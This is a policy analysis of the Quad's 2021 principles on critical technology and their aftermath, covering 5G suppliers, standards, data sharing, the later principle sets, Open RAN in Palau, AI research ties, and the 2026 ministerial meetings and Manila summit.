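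A government might reconcile trusted suppliers with open markets by treating security as part of what makes a product "best". The market then stays open to any vendor that passes the same security test. Australia defends its rules in roughly this way, calling them "country-agnostic" and non-discriminatory. This approach doesn't work for the phrase about shared values, because a company can't change its country's political system the way it can fix its software.

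Excluding vendors also leaves operators with fewer to choose from. The Quad addresses this with its point on interoperability and with Open RAN, which would let a new company enter the market by making only one part of a network.

It is also unclear whether the Quad members trust one another equally. In January 2025, the Biden administration published an export rule for advanced AI chips that gave Australia and Japan almost unrestricted access but capped sales to India. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Japan requires foreign investors to file for screening before investing directly in companies that make chip-manufacturing tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New regulations require foreign entities to seek approval*.

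On subsidies, the leaders accept "transparently-awarded state incentives" as helping competition. The word "transparently" is probably aimed at China. Sharma, in *A Quad alliance for emerging technology*, thought that fear of China as a "strong but opaque tech giant" motivated the principles. But foreign critics of Chinese subsidies object to their size as well as their secrecy, and the Quad wording sets no limit on size.

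That suits the Quad members, which also subsidise their industries. In 2026 India added US$13.3 billion to its semiconductor manufacturing scheme, Barton reported in *India approves nearly US$20B to expand local manufacturing*. Under the 2021 text, India would need to be open about how it chooses the projects and what each company receives, whatever the amount. A Chinese subsidy that met the same condition would be just as acceptable.

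### Who writes technical standards

Most mobile network standards come from 3GPP, an international partnership in which companies' engineers propose specifications and agree on them by consensus. The Quad leaders affirmed the importance of this kind of process, which they call multi-stakeholder and "industry-led, consensus-based", and repeated that last phrase in the *Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards*. Synergia points out that companies that own the technology in a global standard gain control over supply chains, and that other vendors then have to follow.

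The state has a larger role in setting standards in China. About two weeks after the Quad summit, the Communist Party and the State Council issued a national standardisation plan. One of its goals was to move by 2025 from government-led standards to an equal balance between government and market. For international standards, China's 2025 action plan on AI governance relies on established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which only governments vote.

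The difference between China's approach and the Quad's is therefore one of degree. Chinese companies also take part in industry-led bodies, and Huawei is among the most active members of 3GPP. The main difference is that Chinese officials set national goals for standards and companies help meet them, whereas in the Quad's model companies decide what to propose.

India departed from that model in the same year. Its telecoms standards body had developed a variant called 5Gi for widely spaced villages. According to IEEE ComSoc's *5G in India*, 5Gi allows cell sites to be 6 km apart, compared with 1.7 km for the 3GPP version, and the Indian government backed it at the ITU. IndBiz's *Telecom Department Gives Go-ahead For 5G Technology Trials* (2021) reports that officials also encouraged operators to test it in the May 2021 trials. Major vendors complained that it would need significant hardware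 changes, and Synergia warned that India's 5G could become isolated from other markets. India's standards body later agreed to merge 5Gi into the 3GPP standard, which removed the problem.

### Why the data commitment covers only research

The leaders commit to lowering barriers to sharing data and knowledge "for research projects and greater innovation, while protecting research security". This would help a Japanese and an Indian laboratory exchange genome sequences, but it doesn't clearly help a payment company process Indian customers' transactions in Singapore. "Greater innovation" might include commercial data, but the leaders use the phrase in a point about research and never mention trade.

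The Quad didn't explain the limit. The most likely reason is India's position on data. India had declined to join the Osaka Track, an initiative on cross-border data flows that Japan launched at the G20 summit in 2019. Indian officials argued at the time that data was a new form of wealth, that developing countries needed room to make their own rules, and that data rules should be negotiated at the World Trade Organization. India was also in dispute with Google, Mastercard, Visa and Amazon over data localisation rules, which require companies to store data inside the country. Operators in the 5G trials had to keep the resulting data in India.

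Modi would have had to reverse all this to promise free data flows, whereas a promise about research required little of India. Synergia thought that without a wider agreement on storing and transferring data, the principles might remain a "paper tiger". This is a fair criticism of the point on data, but not of those on suppliers and standards, which don't depend on data flows. In 2025 the Taipei Times commentary still described a "data localization deadlock" and suggested privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets researchers analyse data across borders without exposing individuals' records.

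The leaders also promised to ease the movement of skilled staff, but the United States has since made it harder. In September 2025, Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, a work visa that goes mostly to Indians.

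## What followed, and how analysts judged it

Nobody was in charge of reviewing the 2021 principles, so outsiders have to look for the effects themselves. These could include later Quad texts that build on the principles, joint projects that carry them out, a member changing its laws to match, or another government endorsing the text.

### Three more sets of principles

The Quad published further sets of principles on supply chains in 2022, technical standards in 2023 and digital public infrastructure in 2024.

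The Quad's *Common Statement of Principles on Critical Technology Supply Chains* mentions the creation of the working group in March 2021 but not the statement of that September. Supply chains were already on the working group's agenda, so the common statement would probably have appeared without the September one.

The 2022 text does fill a gap in the 2021 principles, which asked suppliers to behave well even though governments mostly feared that Beijing would give Huawei an order. It tells buyers to check whether a supplier is under "foreign influence" that could limit its freedom to operate, and to find out how the supplier could gain access to their systems and sensitive data. This is much closer to the test that Australia had applied to 5G vendors since 2018. The word "autonomy", which in 2021 referred to individuals making their own choices, now refers to suppliers.

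The governments also promised to work with industry to assess whether suppliers act ethically and in line with international law, but gave no method. They recognised every country's right to make "sovereign decisions" about where its technology comes from, which a government could cite if it wanted to keep buying from Huawei.

The standards principles of 2023 are the clearest case of a later text building on the statement. The Quad opened them by citing the 2021 principles and repeating several of their phrases. The titles are easy to confuse, but the 2023 text covers only technical standards. It is also more specific than its parent in a few places:

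- A footnote explains that "industry-led" includes universities, civil society and standards bodies as well as companies.
- Standards should not be a means of forced technology transfer. In 2021 the leaders had mentioned only "illicit" transfer.
- Standards for new technologies should give priority to "managing unwanted bias", privacy and safety.
- AI appears by name, once, in a line supporting "diverse and inclusive data sets".

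A standards committee might, for example, draft a test for facial recognition software like that at the railway station. A delegate from a Quad country could cite the 2023 text to argue that vendors should train the software on faces of every skin tone and report errors for each group. The committee would still have to choose the acceptable error rate. The text is expressly voluntary, as are the supply chain principles.

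The Quad (2024) published the third set of principles, on digital public infrastructure, in September 2024. Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems, such as identity schemes and instant payments, on which governments and companies can build services. India's Aadhaar is the best-known example. ANI's *Quad nations focus on digital public infrastructure, affirm principles of inclusivity, interoperability* lists twelve principles, including human rights, security and privacy, and "grievance redress". Grievance redress is new, since the 2021 principles gave people no way to complain. Under the 2024 text, a pensioner whose fingerprints fail to register should be able to do so.

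That same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) urged the Quad to "move from recognizing potential to delivering tangible support" for such systems. It estimated that at least fifty countries were interested, and that a pilot in a country of under 25 million people should cost no more than $2–3 million. The Quad foreign ministers' 2025 and 2026 fact sheets list no such pilot. The closest item is a workshop to produce a "translation guide" between the four countries' digital identity standards.

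### Standards groups, Open RAN and farming research

Projects are harder to credit to the statement, because the working group already had most of its programme in March 2021, six months before the statement came out.

The AI contact group is the most relevant project, but it has the fewest public results. The White House announced it on the same day as the statement. The Synergia Foundation expected it and a new group of senior cyber officials to follow a democratic model of technology governance, with government and industry working together. The Quad's cyber officials are still meeting, most recently in October 2026, but the AI group does not appear in the foreign ministers' statements or fact sheets of 2025 and 2026. It may have done useful work in private, since a lot of standards diplomacy consists of officials comparing positions before a meeting, but there is no public result to assess.

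The leaders launched the International Standards Cooperation Network in Tokyo in May 2022 to share information on technical standards, according to Ngor Luong and Husanjot Chahal in CFR's *The Future of the Quad’s Technology Cooperation Hangs in the Balance* (2022). The network is also missing from the recent fact sheets, although the work continues under other names. The Quad's *Factsheet* (2026) from a May meeting in New Delhi includes a project on standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

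Open RAN in Palau, a Pacific island country of about 18,000 people, is the most concrete project, and its history shows how slowly the Quad works:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | The new working group gets the task of widening the choice of 5G suppliers |
| September 2021 | The leaders promise to demonstrate in 2022 that open 5G technology is secure and works at scale |
| May 2022 | The four governments conclude a memorandum on supplier diversification and Open RAN |
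| July 2025 | The foreign ministers plan to use "lessons learned" from the deployment in Palau |
| February 2026 | Palau's project selects its trusted suppliers |

Almost five years passed between the working group's creation and the choice of suppliers. Although the ministers were drawing lessons from the deployment seven months before anyone had chosen the suppliers, they may have meant lessons from planning or early trials. In any case, the 2021 principles deserve little credit for Palau, because the task predated them.

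AI-ENGAGE, which funds research on AI, robotics and sensors for farming, is a better candidate. The four countries have awarded over $6 million to six international projects, which should produce tools to improve crop yields and pest control. The leaders committed to this kind of joint research in 2021, and the March list included nothing so specific. However, the fact sheets don't connect AI-ENGAGE to the statement, so the link is a guess.

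### No sign of new laws or endorsements

There is no evidence that any member changed its law because of the 2021 principles, or that any other state endorsed them. Neither appears in the Quad's later statements and fact sheets, the obvious place to announce such developments. The lack of endorsements is not very surprising, since the leaders had given other governments no way to join.

Most of the four countries' telecoms rules, where a legal effect is easiest to imagine, came before September 2021. Japan began screening private operators in 2024, after the Principles were published, but its questions about suppliers' ownership and foreign ties go well beyond the 2021 text. They are closer to the supply chain principles of 2022, though the only link is this resemblance.

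### AI research ties before the statement

The leaders also committed to planning research together, and there is at least a good baseline for judging this. CSET's *Quad AI* (2022) looked at AI papers from 2010 to 2020 with authors from more than one country. Americans co-authored 22 percent of India's international papers and 19 percent of Australia's and of Japan's. The rates of co-authorship among Australia, India and Japan were under 4 percent.

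CSET called this a "hub-spoke model", with the United States at the centre. The United States was also the top foreign investor in AI companies in the other three countries, which invested little in one another's.

The members' ties with China were a further complication. China was the leading AI research partner of the United States, ahead of the other three Quad members combined, and ranked second for Australia, India and Japan. Those three countries each had closer AI ties with China than with one another, in both research and investment. The United States was also the largest foreign investor in Chinese AI companies.

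The United States and China publish far more AI papers than Australia or Japan, so an Indian researcher who chose partners at random would mostly end up with Americans and Chinese. This partly explains the low rates of collaboration among Australia, India and Japan, which are therefore weaker evidence of neglect than they look. CSET's figures also stop the year before the statement, so judging whether it made a difference would require the same count for the years since 2021.

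CSET wanted the four countries to build joint projects on their different strengths, such as Japan's in simulation and India's in data mining. AI-ENGAGE roughly fits that aim, but its six projects will have little effect on national publication figures.

Luong and Chahal, who worked on the CSET study, named three obstacles in their CFR article. The four countries have different laws on sharing data, different priorities abroad, and large economic interests in China. India, for example, was reluctant to join sanctions against Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Luong and Chahal thought loose groupings like the Quad do best where coordination is easy and the benefits are large. They suggested joint funding for privacy-preserving machine learning and for synthetic data, meaning artificial records that researchers can use in place of personal ones.

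These three worries were reasonable in 2022, but a different dispute later held up the Quad's summits. India was due to host one in 2025, but it didn't take place because of trade and tariff tensions between Washington and New Delhi, according to Business Standard's *Quad summit reassures India but leaves its strategic role uncertain* (2026).

### The technology agenda in 2025 and 2026

The foreign ministers kept meeting in the meantime, and in Washington in July 2025 they announced a new four-part agenda covering maritime security, economic security, critical and emerging technology, and disaster relief (Quad, 2025). Their flagship initiative was on critical minerals. The technology part of the accompanying fact sheet (Quad, 2025) was fairly modest. Besides Palau and AI-ENGAGE, it covered fellowships for science and engineering students, including a new Indian scheme for fifty undergraduates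 from the region.

At their next meeting, in New Delhi in May 2026, the Quad (2026) ministers said they cooperate on technology to "protect security interests, strengthen supply chains, and sustain competitive, strong economies", whereas the leaders in 2021 had started from democratic values and human rights. The ministers still wanted interoperable networks, sound standards and less dependence on single vendors, so the 2021 statement's points on trust and markets have lasted better than those on values. It's unclear whether the statement helped those points last, since the four governments had their own reasons to support them.

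At a third meeting, in Atlanta on 31 October 2026, the ministers said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, partly through a new "Quad SI Accelerator". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. Jha (2026) pointed out in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* that the ministers didn't say how much each country would pay or how they would distribute the money. The ministers also planned to look for weak points in the supply of chips and AI hardware, and to draw up a list of trusted 5G projects.

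As in 2021, the Quad did not name China, though its ministers expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion (Shalal, 2026, *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*). U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further and said that the Quad "is not an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition", according to Jiji Press's *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026). Jiji noted that Donald Trump hoped to meet Xi Jinping twice more before the end of the year.

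### The Manila summit

On 17 November 2026, Trump, Narendra Modi, Anthony Albanese and Sanae Takaichi met in Manila for the first Quad leaders' summit in two years. In a joint press release of about a page (Quad, 2026), they affirmed the importance of the AI accelerator, which is meant to coordinate and fund "access, deployment, and technical assistance" across the region. They also announced a business forum for early 2027, a joint exercise for maritime patrol aircraft and closer cooperation on cybersecurity.

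The press release does not cite the 2021 principles. It does not mention democracy or human rights either, and the word "values" doesn't occur. Earlier Quad texts show that these references disappeared in stages:

| Quad text | Democracy | Human rights | The 2021 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards principles, 2023 | "shared democratic values" | Yes | Cited |
| Foreign ministers, July 2025 | "our four democracies" | No | No |
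| Foreign ministers, May 2026 | "four leading democracies" | No | No |
| Leaders, November 2026 | No | No | No |

Brevity probably doesn't fully explain why the leaders' press release leaves out human rights. It is much shorter than the ministers' statements, but it mentions electricity cables and counterterrorism, and the ministers' statements didn't mention human rights either.

The $85 million is also missing from the press release. Trump repeated the figure in Manila, where *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* reported that he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". The 2021 preamble also links technology to shared values, but the leaders then wanted those values to shape how people design, govern and use technology, which could in principle count against a Quad government. Trump wanted countries that share those values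 to lead in AI. His version resembles the regime reading of "authoritarian surveillance", under which it matters who runs a system, not what it does.

"Trusted" AI is just as open to interpretation. A Pacific island government might apply to the accelerator for help with a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. "Trusted" could mean that the chatbot protects users' privacy and lets them appeal to a human, or only that it comes from an American company and runs on chips from an approved supplier. The press release doesn't define the term, and the 2021 principles would have been the obvious text to cite.

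The governments' other new AI commitment has even less to do with democracy. Pax Silica is a U.S.-led coalition for securing AI supply chains, which the Quad's foreign ministers welcomed in May as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda". Two days before the Manila summit, ten of its members signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) lists the signatories as the four Quad countries, Britain, Israel, Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies in which voters can't replace the government, so membership evidently doesn't require shared democratic values.

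American policy on access to AI also had conflicting aims. Shortly before Trump arrived in Manila, his administration announced that data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia would need a U.S. licence to buy advanced AI chips, in order to keep the chips from reaching China. For a company in Jakarta, the licence may well matter more than a share of $85 million. That sum is about fourteen times what AI-ENGAGE has awarded, but less than 1% of the $13.3 billion that India alone added to its chip manufacturing scheme in 2026.

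### Verdicts on the summit and the Quad

Business Standard was the most sceptical, calling the Quad "a tactical instrument for the US" rather than a central part of American strategy. Its editorial argued that most of the Manila announcements referred to projects already under way. That criticism is slightly unfair to the AI accelerator, which was less than three weeks old, but the leaders did add little to what their ministers had announced in Atlanta. The editorial also noted that India is supposed to host the next summit and that nobody has set a date.

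Indian opinion varied. Deccan Chronicle's *Fresh Impetus For Quad A Plus From Manila Summit* (2026) welcomed Trump's enthusiasm, particularly about AI, though the newspaper took SI to stand for "Superior intelligence". The Hindustan Times' *Beyond the optics of a quiet Quad* (2026) described the summit as brief and largely overlooked, but credited it with advancing practical cooperation on maritime surveillance, logistics, cybersecurity and energy.

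The meeting took place two days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Speaking before the summit, Sameer Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment called the timing "a powerful reminder" that Washington still gives priority to the Quad in competing with China. He also found it significant that the host country, the Philippines, has a territorial dispute with Beijing. Business Standard thought the outcome in Shenzhen might decide the date of the next Quad summit. Both comments tie the Quad to Washington's dealings with Beijing, and neither depends on what the four governments do about technology.

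The strongest argument for the Quad is its steady work between summits. In May 2026, the Stimson Center's *Takeaways from the Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting* described "looming questions" about whether the group would continue and what it was achieving. ORF America's *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* answered that the Quad, despite its reputation for meetings over substance, had been working "more intensively on a narrower set of issues". It counted at least four new outcomes from the New Delhi meeting alone.

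The record since 2021 partly supports ORF America. Palau has its suppliers, and the ministers report that the Quad has helped to connect all the Pacific Islands Forum countries by undersea cable. But ORF America picked out critical minerals, disaster relief, maritime security and undersea cables. The Hindustan Times also left AI off its list of areas where the summit had made progress. So even the Quad's supporters mostly defend it for work that has little to do with how technology should be designed or governed.
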